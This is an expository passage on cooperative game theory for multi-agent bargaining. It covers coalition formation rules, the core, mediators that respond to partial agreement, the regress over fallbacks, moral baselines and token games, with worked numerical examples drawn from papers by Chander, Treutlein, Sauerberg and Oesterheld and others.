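If two agents, A and B, are negotiating a protocol and one refuses, the other has nobody to run it with. With a third agent, C, failure can be partial, because A and B can still cooperate if C refuses. They can abandon the protocol, continue without C, or punish C. C's incentive to refuse depends on which of these it expects.

*Endogenous Formation of Coalitions* (Hart and Kurz, 1983) models group formation as a game in which each player names the group it wants to join. Under the γ (gamma) rule, a group forms only if all its intended members name it, so a single refusal leaves the others on their own. Under the δ (delta) rule, the players who named the group still form one without the player who refused.

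### How each response changes the incentive to refuse

*The γ-Core and Coalition Formation* (Chander, 2003) gives an example with three identical countries, which can stand in for A, B and C. A country's output is the square root of its emissions, and its payoff is its output minus the total emissions of all three. A country acting alone counts only the harm to itself and emits 1/4. Two countries acting together count the harm to both and emit 1/16 each. If all three act together, they emit 1/36 each.

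We set the payoff without any agreement to 0 and multiply all differences by 24 to make the payoffs whole numbers. Each country then gets 8 if all three sign. The table shows what happens if C refuses.

| Response of A and B | A and B get | C gets |
|---|---|---|
| Let the protocol lapse | 0 each | 0 |
| Continue without C | 3 each | 9 |
| Punish C by emitting 1 each, four times the selfish level | −24 each | −36 |

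If A and B continue, C gains a point by refusing, because it benefits from their cuts without making its own. A and B have the same incentive, so the agreement of all three is unstable. Once one country is outside, neither of the other two wants to leave, since that would reduce its payoff from 3 to 0. In the stable result, two countries sign and one does not, for a total of 15 points instead of 24. Each would rather be the one outside, which makes this a version of Chicken. If two hold out at once, everyone gets 0.

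If the protocol lapses, C loses 8 points by refusing. But once C has refused, A and B would do better by continuing, so C may not believe that they will let the protocol lapse. A threat to punish C is even harder to believe, since punishment would leave A and B each 27 points worse off than continuing. It has the same weakness as the two-party threats described earlier.

Both rules occur in treaties. Chander notes that the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty resembles the γ rule because it takes effect only once every country that has or could build nuclear weapons has signed. When the United States refused to join the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, Chander asked whether the other countries would implement or abandon it. They implemented it, as under the δ rule, and it took effect in 2005.

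### Breaking up in order to start again

Chander and Tulkens (1997), in *The Core of an Economy with Multilateral Environmental Externalities*, apply the γ rule to agreements on cross-border pollution. They assume that when some countries leave an agreement, the others stop cooperating and each does what is best for itself. They consider this more plausible than the others polluting as much as possible to punish those who left, which might hurt the punishers too. They also reject the assumption that the others carry on as before, because a change in some countries' emissions can give the rest a reason to adjust theirs.

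In their model, the assumption that the remaining countries stop cooperating is pessimistic for a country that is considering leaving. If they kept cooperating, they would pollute less, and the country that left would benefit. In other settings, cooperation among the remaining agents harms outsiders, as when two firms join forces against a third, so the pessimistic assumption is that the others stay together.

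Critics called the γ rule arbitrary, since A and B would give up 3 points each by breaking up. Chander answers that the break-up need not be final. With no agreement in force, all three countries get 0 and can gain by signing the original agreement, which gives each of them 8. A and B may therefore break up as a step toward full agreement. If C foresees this, it has nothing to gain by refusing. This argument requires that groups can re-form. Chander contrasts it with a model by Ray and Vohra (1997), in which groups can split but never merge. In that model, A and B stay together and C benefits from their cuts.

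In two-party talks, the prospect of a second attempt made the threat of defection less frightening. Here it makes the threat to break up more believable, but it still reduces how much a country can lose by refusing. Suppose the three countries receive these payoffs every day, and a break-up would last one day before everyone signed. C would lose 8 points once if A and B broke up, but gain a point every day if they stayed together. If C values each day's payoff 1% less than the previous day's, it can expect to gain by refusing whenever it thinks A and B have more than about a 7% chance of staying together. Chander avoids this problem by assuming that a country refuses only if it would gain in every outcome that might follow, but a less cautious country might take the risk.

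### The core

Under Nash's solution, no agent does worse than at the disagreement point, but two agents might still do better by leaving together. The core is the set of deals for which no subgroup, acting alone, could give every one of its members more. A subgroup can be anything from a single agent to all the agents together.

What a subgroup can achieve may depend on what everyone else does, so the core depends on the assumed fallback. If Chander's three countries can also pay each other, they can divide their 24 points in any way.

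| If some countries leave, the others | Deals in the core |
|---|---|
| Act individually | Many, including (8, 8, 8) |
| Stay together | None |
| Pollute without limit | Every efficient deal, including (24, 0, 0) |

If the others then act individually, a country that leaves alone gets 0 and a pair that leaves together gets 3 each. Neither would gain by leaving a deal that gives each country 8, but B and C would reject one that gives A all 24 points. If the others stay together, each country can get 9 by leaving alone, so keeping all three would take 27 points, and they have only 24. If the others would respond by polluting without limit, no country would leave, however bad the deal.

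The economist Karl-Göran Mäler used this last assumption in 1989 to study acid rain. He concluded that the core was useless because it contained every efficient deal. Chander and Tulkens prove that with the γ rule, their model always has a deal in the core. That deal combines coordinated emissions cuts with payments between countries.

### When two agents do better alone

Treutlein gives an example in which Nash's solution is outside the core even though stable deals exist. Each of three agents, A, B and C, can pursue its own aims, an aim that A and B share, or a compromise among all three. The table shows what each choice contributes to each agent's payoff. An agent's total payoff is the sum of the contributions it receives.

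| Agent | Own aims | Shared aim of A and B | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| B | (0, 3, 0) | (2.5, 2.5, 0) | (2, 2, 2) |
| C | (0, 0, 3) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |

Without a deal, each agent pursues its own aims and gets 3. This is also the threat point, because no agent can improve its position by threatening anything else. Nash's solution gives A and B 4.33 each and C 5.67. To reach it, A and B each choose the compromise two thirds of the time and their shared aim one third of the time, while C keeps pursuing its own aims.

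All three gain compared with having no deal, but A and B can get 5 each by pursuing their shared aim without C. C gains the most although it contributes nothing to the others, because A and B can help C at little loss to themselves while C can barely help them. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same defect. It gives C the largest gain because C could gain the most from a deal. One stable deal is (5, 5, 3), which leaves C with what it would have had anyway.

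In another of Treutlein's examples, C benefits when A and B pursue their separate aims.

| Agent | Own aims | Shared aim of A and B | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| B | (0, 5, 5) | (4, 4, 0) | (3, 3, 6) |
| C | (0, 0, 5) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The only equilibrium is for each agent to pursue its own aims, which gives A, B and C payoffs of (5, 5, 15). If A and B compromise while C pursues its own aims, everyone does better, with payoffs of (6, 6, 17). This is also the Nash bargaining solution. But A and B can get 8 each by pursuing their shared aim, which would leave C with 5.

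Suppose agents left out of a deal fall back on equilibrium play. C can then refuse any deal worth less than 15 to it, expecting A and B to return to their separate aims. A and B can together refuse any deal that gives both of them less than 8. Treutlein shows that no deal satisfies everyone, so the core is empty. A and B can both get 8 only if both always pursue their shared aim, and C then gets at most 5.

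Payments between the agents would not help, because the three can produce at most 29 points in total, while A and B together would need 16 and C would need 15. They can't agree because C believes it can count on 15. If C expected A and B to cooperate without it, it could count on only 5. With payments, the three could then settle on (8.5, 8.5, 12), for example.

Treutlein assumes instead that outsiders may form any groups and adopt any efficient compromise within them, but may not make threats. Treutlein proves that a stable deal then always exists if payoffs are sums of separate contributions, as they are here. In this example, (8, 8, 5) is stable without payments under that assumption. C cannot improve on it alone, because A and B might pursue their shared aim whether or not C agrees. C still gets 10 points less than if nobody had cooperated.

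Bargaining may not lead to a stable deal even when one exists. Treutlein suggests moving the disagreement point to what each agent could get alone if the others formed whichever efficient groups were worst for it. This is not enough to make Nash's solution stable. Where C can barely help the others, the disagreement point remains (3, 3, 3), so A and B still prefer to leave. Where C benefits from their separate aims, the disagreement point becomes (5, 5, 5) and Nash's solution becomes (7, 7, 11), but A and B can still get 8 each without C.

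As Treutlein notes, a disagreement point that is itself in the core would work. But no deal can make everyone better off than a deal in the core, so choosing such a point comes close to choosing the agreement itself.

### Mediators that respond to partial agreement

A protocol can specify in advance what its remaining members will do if someone refuses. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) provide a way to model this, which they developed further in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009). Their mediator, like those in *CoopEval*, acts only for agents that delegate to it. Its plan contains a joint action for every group of agents that might delegate. With agents A, B and C, the plan covers all three together, each pair, and each agent alone.

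The simplest kind of mediator lets agents say only whether they delegate. According to *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023), Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that such a mediator can achieve any outcome that a more elaborate one can achieve with everyone delegating in equilibrium. In games where all players are in the same position, some mediator can always achieve the highest possible total payoff this way.

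A mediator can follow either of Hart and Kurz's rules. In a proof in *CoopEval*, the mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf only if all players delegate. Otherwise it plays a base-game equilibrium for those who delegated, as under the γ rule. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (McAleer, Lanier, Dennis et al., 2021) proposes a mediator that is closer to the δ rule. It chooses actions that maximize the total payoff of whichever agents delegate, without making any of them worse off.

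Ivanov and colleagues show that a response between these two can work better than either. In their example, three agents, A, B and C, can each contribute 3 points to a common fund, which doubles the total and divides it equally among all three. If all contribute, each gains 3 points. If only A and B contribute, they gain 1 each and C gains 4.

| If C refuses, the mediator contributes for A and B | A and B gain | C gains |
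|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 each | 0 |
| With probability 3/4 each | 0.75 each | 3 |
| Always | 1 each | 4 |

If the mediator always contributes for the remaining pair, C does better by staying out. If the mediator contributes with probability 3/4, C gains 3 on average whether or not C delegates. A higher probability would give C a reason to refuse, and a lower one would leave A and B worse off than necessary. When Ivanov and colleagues trained a mediator by trial and error, it learned to contribute with a probability of about 0.77. A designer could choose 0.7 instead to give C a definite reason to join, since C would then gain only 2.8 by refusing.

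The γ rule would deter C too, but if C failed to join because of a software fault, A and B would lose all their gains. A partial response lets them keep most of what they could earn together. In Chander's example, an even smaller risk of collapse is enough. If A and B let the protocol lapse one time in nine after a refusal, C expects 8 whether it refuses or signs.

The mediator also removes some of the doubt about whether A and B would follow through, because once they have delegated, they cannot reconsider after C refuses. This helps only if they cannot withdraw from the mediator and quickly set up a new one.

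Deterring individuals from refusing does not always deter groups. Monderer and Tennenholtz therefore also study strong mediated equilibria, in which no group can gain by refusing together. Treutlein's game in which C benefits from the separate aims of A and B shows the difference. Suppose a mediator offers (7, 7, 11). If C alone refuses, the mediator has A and B pursue their shared aim, which leaves C with 5. If A or B alone refuses, the mediator has the other pursue its own aims, which leaves the one who refused with 5, so no agent gains by refusing alone.

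If A and B refuse together, however, the mediator acts only for C, and C cannot reduce their payoffs. A and B can then get 8 each by pursuing their shared aim. They would still need a way to enforce this agreement, because either could get 9 by returning to its own aims while the other kept its promise.

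## Does the fallback itself need agreement?

Someone has to choose a mediator's plan for refusals, and someone had to choose the timetable in the example of A and B. If the two sides want different fallbacks, it may seem that they must agree on one before they can bargain over anything else. The argument runs as follows:

1. The deal depends on the fallback.
2. The two sides want different fallbacks.
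3. They therefore have to bargain over the fallback.
4. That bargaining needs a fallback of its own, and the problem starts again.

If every step held, A and B would need an endless series of earlier agreements before they could discuss P and Q.

The deal usually depends on the fallback. In the running example, A's share ranges from 4 to 6 depending on the fallback used. There are exceptions, such as when the fallback is an outside option too poor for its owner to take.

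The sides also want different fallbacks, though their interests only partly conflict. If the talks are sure to succeed, each side cares only about the difference between the two fallback payoffs, so a change that helps one hurts the other. If the talks may fail, both also want to make failure less harmful.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the agents have to bargain over the fallback, because only one of the three kinds of fallback needs agreement in advance. Either agent can refuse a deal without the other's consent, and each can then carry on as before or defect by itself. A default scheme such as the timetable needs agreement because it works only if both agents follow it. If B's developer signed up to it and A's did not, A would ignore it if negotiation failed, and (2, 4) would not be the fallback.

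Bargaining over a fallback also needs a fallback, but not necessarily a new one. The parties can act the same way whether talks fail over the fallback or over the protocol.

### If bargaining never fails

Let d0 be the fallback that applies if A and B agree on nothing at all. Suppose they first negotiate over replacing it with another fallback, d, and that all bargaining ends in an efficient deal. Let x(d) be the deal they would later reach with d as the fallback.

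If the preliminary talks fail, A and B bargain over the protocol with d0 still as the fallback, and they reach x(d0). Each can therefore count on its payoff from x(d0) and will reject any d that would lead to less. But x(d0) is efficient, so any deal that is better for one agent is worse for the other. The agents will therefore accept a new fallback only if it leaves both payoffs unchanged.

With the status quo of (3, 1) as d0, A can count on a payoff of 6. It would veto mutual defection as the new fallback, because its payoff would fall to 5, and the timetable, because its payoff would fall to 4. A would accept replacing (3, 1) with (2, 0), but the deal would still be (6, 4).

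The argument does not use Nash's formula, and it also applies to any earlier round of talks. If A and B first negotiated over which fallback should govern their talks about the fallback, they would still end up at x(d0). However many preliminary rounds they add, the result depends only on what they would do if they never agreed on anything.

The outcome is less certain if a failure in the preliminary talks ends all contact, so that the agents get (3, 1) immediately. Suppose they can choose any of the three fallbacks or a lottery over them. Nash's rule still leads to (6, 4), since that deal remains available. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would have given (5.4, 4.6) without preliminary talks, but now gives about (5, 5), because the available fallbacks change the most each agent could get.

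This result also explains why A would not accept the timetable once it knew its position. A's developer might have accepted the timetable earlier, before anyone knew which agent it would favor, or in return for something else.

But even fully informed bargainers may fail to reach an efficient deal. Binmore and colleagues discuss a version of the alternating-offers game in which both players pay the same fixed cost for each round. If the cost is small, in some equilibria players refuse offers and delay agreement, and the delay may persist even as the rounds get shorter.

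### If talks can fail

Suppose that talks fail 20% of the time whatever the fallback. When they succeed, A and B reach the deal given by Nash's formula.

| Fallback | Deal if talks succeed | A expects | B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (5, 5) | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| (3, 3) | (5, 5) | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| (3, 1) | (6, 4) | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| (2, 4) | (4, 6) | 3.6 | 5.6 |

If talks succeed with probability 0.8 and a deal gives each agent 5 points, each agent expects 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 4 points with a fallback of (0, 0), and 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 3 = 4.6 points with a fallback of (3, 3). The deal is the same in both cases, but with (3, 3) each agent gets 3 more points if talks fail, so both should agree to replace (0, 0) with (3, 3).

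A party may veto a new fallback even if it improves both parties' fallback payoffs. B would veto replacing mutual defection with the status quo of (3, 1), because B would gain a point in the 20% of cases where the talks fail but lose a point in the 80% where they succeed. A would veto the timetable for similar reasons. But they could toss a coin before the talks to choose between the status quo and the timetable, which would give each an expected payoff of 4.5.

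If the fallback pays d1 to A and d2 to B, A expects 4 + 0.6d1 − 0.4d2 and B expects 4 + 0.6d2 − 0.4d1. Both gain from a milder fallback if A's fallback payoff rises by between two thirds and one and a half times as much as B's. This range widens as failure becomes more likely. If failure is impossible, the range shrinks to equal increases, which leave both expected payoffs unchanged.

Agreements of this kind exist. *A theory of agreements in the shadow of conflict* (Esteban and Sákovics, 2008) mentions countries at war that agree to spare civilian targets or give up certain weapons, and parties to a lawsuit that settle part of their dispute before trial.

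A milder fallback might also encourage tougher demands, making failure more likely. In the example, (3, 3) remains better than (0, 0) unless it raises the failure rate from 20% to 50% or more. Rasmusen's model, in which each side chooses how tough to be, gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the sides' shares are proportional to their toughness and the chance of failure is the fourth power of their combined toughness. With (0, 0) as the fallback, the talks fail 20% of the time. With (3, 3), they fail about 38% of the time, and each side expects about 4.2. The extra failures cancel more than half of the benefit, but both sides still gain. The exact figures depend on how steeply the risk rises with toughness.

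Once both sides can gain from a milder fallback, they again have something to bargain over. A would prefer (4, 3) to (3, 3), and B would prefer (3, 4). If they improved the fallback all the way to (5, 5), it would be as good as a deal, and choosing it would amount to choosing the protocol. These preliminary talks can fail too, but the agents would keep their original fallback and could still bargain over the protocol.

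### Fallbacks that follow from the facts

Economists often avoid the regress by treating the fallback as something to predict. Esteban and Sákovics insist that a modeler may not choose what happens after negotiation fails, because that outcome is part of the situation being modeled. They replace the single disagreement point with a disagreement function, which gives the outcome of a conflict for every possible set of stakes.

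They illustrate this with a contest for a prize. Each side spends effort, and its chance of winning is proportional to its effort multiplied by its power. Suppose one side is twice as powerful as the other and the cost of effort is proportional to its cube. In the only equilibrium, both sides make the same effort, and the stronger one wins two thirds of the time. Net of the cost of effort, the conflict is worth 59% of the prize to the stronger side and 26% to the weaker. With these payoffs as the fallback, Nash's rule divides the prize 67 to 33.

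Esteban and Sákovics's own solution gives about 70 to 30. It contains a regress, like the one in the earlier example of two siblings and an inheritance. The regress converges because the amount still in dispute keeps shrinking. Esteban and Sákovics prove that it leads to a single efficient deal as long as, in a conflict, at least one side could always keep a noticeable part of what is at stake.

The prediction is harder when the conflict has several equilibria. Esteban and Sákovics suggest using each side's worst equilibrium payoff as its fallback. In the game where A and B choose each morning whether to rush or wait, this would make the fallback (2, 2) and the deal (5, 5). But this is a modeler's convention, and A has no reason to accept 2 as its fallback if it expects to rush while B waits.

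In Nash's threat game, each side instead sets its own part of the fallback, so the two never have to agree on one. With the courtesies at stake, this led to a deal of (5.5, 4.5). Renegotiation programs also let each side choose its own default. Nash's method does require something to hold the sides to their threats, which Esteban and Sákovics call an "umpire." They avoid the need for one by assuming that each side will do what is best for it once a conflict begins. Under Nash's method, A and B would have to accept an umpire or have one imposed on them, although agreeing on who will enforce commitments may be easier than agreeing on a fallback.

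### Moral baselines

A moral theory could settle the fallback by determining what each side is entitled to expect. Hobbes took the state of nature, meaning life without common rules, as the point from which people make agreements. Esteban and Sákovics follow him in taking the parties' relative strength as given, and they morally judge only the conditions that produced that strength.

The economist James Buchanan defended a similar baseline in *The Limits of Liberty* (1975). He imagined people in anarchy dividing their effort between producing goods, seizing them and defending them, until nobody could gain by changing their own mix. The resulting distribution is the starting point for a first agreement, which frees everyone from the effort of seizing and defending. For A and B, the corresponding baseline would be an equilibrium of the base game.

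The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that bargaining should not start from the results of coercion, because people who had accepted bad terms under coercion would have no reason to keep to them once it stopped. His baseline leaves out anything one party gains by making another worse off than it would have been if the first party were absent.

On this view, B's ability to jam A's jobs would not entitle it to demand a better deal. B could still threaten to withdraw its courtesies, because A would not have had them without B. But without B, A would also have had the whole computing pool to itself. Whether B harms A by using the pool at all depends on who has a right to it, and the two developers could disagree about that as they do about the fallback.

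Brian Barry criticized both kinds of baseline in *Theories of Justice* (1989), arguing that fair terms should not depend on how well each party would do without an agreement. His criticism points to a difficulty for Gauthier in particular, because a strong party that cares only about its own payoff has little reason to accept a baseline that ignores its strength, and parties that already care about fairness would not need a baseline because they could judge the protocols directly.

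A moral baseline can therefore end the regress only between agents that already accept the same one. Even agents that agree to respect the status quo may differ over what it is. Under the four meanings of "status quo" described earlier, A received between 4.5 and 6 points. Two developers could avoid the dispute by building the same baseline into their agents before either knew which side it would favor.

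### Putting rival rules to a game

A and B can also disagree about the bargaining rule. With the status quo as the fallback, A prefers Nash's rule, which gives it 6, to the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which gives it 5.4. B prefers the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule. If they need a rule to choose between rules, they face another regress.

In *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, van Damme (1986) turned this choice into a game. Each player names a bargaining rule and demands the payoff it would receive under that rule. If the demands are incompatible, the players discard every outcome that gives either of them more than it demanded. They then apply their rules to the remaining outcomes, make new demands and repeat the process. The disagreement point stays the same throughout.

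Suppose A names Nash's rule and B names the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

| Round | A demands | B demands |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4.60 |
| 2 | 6 | 4.27 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.13 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.06 |
| Limit | 6 | 4 |

A's demand never changes, because removing outcomes that Nash's rule would not have chosen does not affect its choice. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, discarding outcomes lowers the highest payoff B could get in each round, so B's demand falls until it is compatible with A's. B ends up with 4, the same as if it had also named Nash's rule.

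Van Damme proved that Nash's rule is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. The proof covers rules that are efficient, treat the players alike, ignore the units of payoffs and respond to attitudes toward risk in the usual way. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, reached the same conclusion using a different game, which allows any rule and any number of players.

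The procedure can waste part of the gains. If A named the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule and B named Nash's, they would demand 5.4 and 4, and nobody would get the remaining 0.6 points. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) pointed out this inefficiency and proposed a repaired version that still favors Nash's rule.

The result also depends on the game chosen to compare the rules. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes a different procedure in which only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium choice. The mechanism in Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, leads to Nash's solution if players cannot revise their claims and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them freely. Players who know which rule each procedure leads to could therefore argue about the procedure. These results all take the disagreement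 point as given, so A and B cannot use them to choose a fallback.

### Token games

Token games let A and B improve on the no-deal outcome even if they can't predict it or they predict different things. In a token game, players first commit to taking particular real actions for each combination of moves they might announce. They then announce their moves, which have no effect in themselves.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld illustrate the idea with a version of Chicken in which player 2 has a third option, to concede. Conceding gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing, whatever player 1 does. Player 2 would never concede on its own, because swerving always gives it more. But the total of 8 is higher than the 6 the players can otherwise get, and they can share it if they can pay each other.

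In the token game, each player announces "dare" or "swerve". The announcements have the following results.

| Announcements | Payoffs in Chicken | Payoffs in the token game | What the players actually do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both dare | (−9, −9) | (−2, −2) | Both dare with probability 5/12; otherwise both swerve |
| Only player 1 dares | (5, 1) | (5, 3) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 3 |
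| Only player 2 dares | (1, 5) | (3, 5) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 5 |
| Both swerve | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | Player 2 concedes and player 1 pays it 4 |

Every payoff v in Chicken has become 0.5v + 2.5. A player who dares while the other swerves still gets 5, and every other payoff is higher. If the players announce whatever moves they would have made in Chicken, neither can end up worse off than by playing Chicken.

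They therefore do not need to agree on how Chicken would have gone. Suppose each plans to dare and is 95% sure the other will swerve. Each expects 4.3 from Chicken, so would turn down a coin toss worth 3. But each expects 4.65 from the token game, so both would accept it. Both then dare, and each gets −2 on average instead of −9.

The token game halves both the loss from a crash and the reward for daring, so it doesn't make daring more attractive than it is in Chicken. In Chicken, daring gains a player 2 points if the other swerves and loses it 10 if the other dares. In the token game, it gains 1 and loses 5. In both games, a player should dare only if it thinks the chance that the other will dare is below one in six. This is an advantage over a milder fallback, which reduces the harm from failure but not the reward for holding out.

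Token games rest on two assumptions about play:

1. Players never choose an action if another action is better for them whatever the others do, and removing such an action does not change how they play.
2. Players treat two games in the same way if, after such removals, the games differ only in the names of the moves and in the scale and starting point of each player's payoffs.

These assumptions let us compare two games without predicting the outcome of either. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) argue in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* that this is often the best anyone can do, since they regard the choice between equilibria as "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". Chaining simple comparisons is enough to find every safe improvement that follows from these two assumptions, whereas under arbitrary assumptions about how games relate, checking whether one game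 is a safe improvement on another can be computationally intractable.

The assumption about equivalent games is the more doubtful one. A person might react to seeing a large loss instead of weighing gains against losses, and a language model might recognize the ordinary version of Chicken from its training data but not the token version. Sauerberg and Oesterheld support their proposals with proofs and simulations, which cannot show how real players would behave.

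The players must also keep their commitments, but they do not need to read each other's code. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) stresses that any observer can check whether the players did what the announcements required. The players can seal their announcements before revealing them and use public randomness for lotteries, and a court or the risk to their reputations can enforce the result. Token games therefore suit people and companies, as well as AI systems whose workings nobody can inspect well enough for a program game.

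### When a token game can help

Payments are not always necessary. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* gives the example of two countries that claim a newly navigable seaway. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement, and can claim either the disputed part or the whole seaway. Claiming the whole seaway is a bad move on its own, but it can be useful in a lottery. If the dispute would have given one country 5 and the other 0, they can give the whole seaway to the first country with probability 2/3 and to the second with probability 1/3. The payoffs are (8, −1) if the first country wins and (−1, 8) if the second does, so the expected payoffs are (5, 2).

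Such improvements exist only if at least one possible outcome is inefficient, where an outcome is possible if it remains after the players remove the actions they would never choose. If a possible outcome is efficient, the token game cannot improve it for one player without hurting the other, so both payoffs must stay the same. If two different payoffs of a player must stay the same, all of that player's payoffs must, because the token game can change only their scale and starting point.

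For two players with no payments, this gives the following conditions:

- If no possible outcome is efficient, a token game can help.
- If the possible outcomes include two or more different efficient payoff pairs, it cannot.
- If they include exactly one, the answer depends mainly on whether it gives the players their highest or lowest possible payoffs.

In ordinary Chicken, (5, 1) and (1, 5) are both efficient, so a token game without payments cannot help.

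Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later work shows that a commitment to destroy some of one's own payoff can make a few more improvements possible. Such a commitment lets the players keep one side's payoffs in the required pattern while raising the other's. In two-player games where ordinary token games fail, it can help only one of the players.

Payments make a larger difference. A token game with payments can always help if no possible outcome has the highest total payoff available. If some outcomes do, it can still help when one player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes, that payoff is the player's highest or lowest, and the player has at least one other possible payoff. Ordinary Chicken also fails this test, because its three outcomes without a crash all have the highest total of 6 and each player's payoff varies among them.

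In such cases, the players could sell an outsider a promise to pay 24 points if both announce "dare". They commit to actually playing an outcome worth 6 in total, then use payments to give each player the payoff that their announced moves would earn in Chicken. If both announce "dare", paying the outsider leaves each with −9. If each dares with probability 1/6, the promise is worth 2/3 of a point, and the players can divide whatever the outsider pays for it. If the outsider pays 2/3 of a point, their expected total rises from 5⅓ to 6. The sale must not affect how they play, so they cannot commit to any moves before it, the buyer cannot influence them, and the price stays hidden until the end. With a willing buyer, this works in almost every game in which the total payoff can vary.

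To see how often the other methods would help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 two-player games for each size from 3 to 9 actions per player, drawing every payoff at random between 0 and 1. The table shows the percentage of games in which each method offered a safe improvement. In the last two rows, the players change the goals of representatives who play for them.

| Method | Any improvement | Only one player can gain | Both can gain |
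|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing on one outcome | 7.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Agreeing on one outcome, with payments | 10.1 | 0 | 10.1 |
| Token game | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.1 |
| Token game, with destroyed payoffs | 10.6 | 2.6 | 8.0 |
| Token game, with payments | 46.3 | 33.0 | 13.3 |
| Changed goals | 6.4 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Changed goals, with payments | 12.1 | 0 | 12.1 |

Token games with payments offer an improvement in nearly half of the games, far more often than any other method. But most of these improvements help only one player, so the other has no positive reason to agree. If both must gain, token games with payments help in 13.3% of games, compared with 12.1% for changed goals with payments. Real disputes do not have random payoffs, and games in which agents would want a cooperation protocol probably leave more value unused than these random games do.

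### Choosing among token games

A and B can use a token game to settle their dispute over the computing pool without agreeing on who would have given way. This is possible because the protocols give them a total of 10, while rushing or waiting gives them at most 8. Suppose they add 1 to every payoff. If A would have rushed while B waited, the payoffs rise from (6, 2) to (7, 3), which they can get by using protocol P. If B would have rushed while A waited, they use protocol Q and get (3, 7). They can produce the other results with lotteries over the protocols and mutual defection.

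But this is only one of many possible token games. The table compares it with one that turns each payoff v into 0.5v + 3 and with one that favors A.

| Announcements | No token game | Add 1 | 0.5v + 3 | Favors A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rushes, B waits | (6, 2) | (7, 3) | (6, 4) | (7, 3) |
| B rushes, A waits | (2, 6) | (3, 7) | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| Both wait | (3, 3) | (4, 4) | (4.5, 4.5) | (4.75, 3.75) |
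| Both rush | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (2.5, 1.5) |

All three token games are safe for both agents, but A would argue for the last, and B would argue for its mirror image. This is the same selection problem as with renegotiation programs. If the agents can't agree on a token game, they again need a fallback, which is to play the original game.

This dispute is in one way easier than the original, because A and B both know that each of these token games would leave them no worse off, even if they disagree completely about how the original game would go. In the original dispute, each expected to rush while the other waited, so no deal looked acceptable to both. They now have several acceptable options and may fail to agree only because each holds out for a better one.

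Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this conflict arises in their random games. When both players could gain from a token game, they preferred different token games in 63% of cases with payments and 39% without. With changed goals and no payments, the figure was about 3%. Payments create more opportunities for improvement but also give the players more to disagree about, because any gain can go to either player.

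These figures assume that both agents consider every outcome equally likely and know that the other does too. In practice, their preferences would depend on private expectations. An agent that expects to rush while the other waits prefers adding 1, which gives it 7, to 0.5v + 3, which gives it 6. An agent that fears both will rush has the opposite preference, because adding 1 would give it only 1, while 0.5v + 3 would give it 3. Either agent might therefore push for adding 1 to look confident, hoping the other will then wait.
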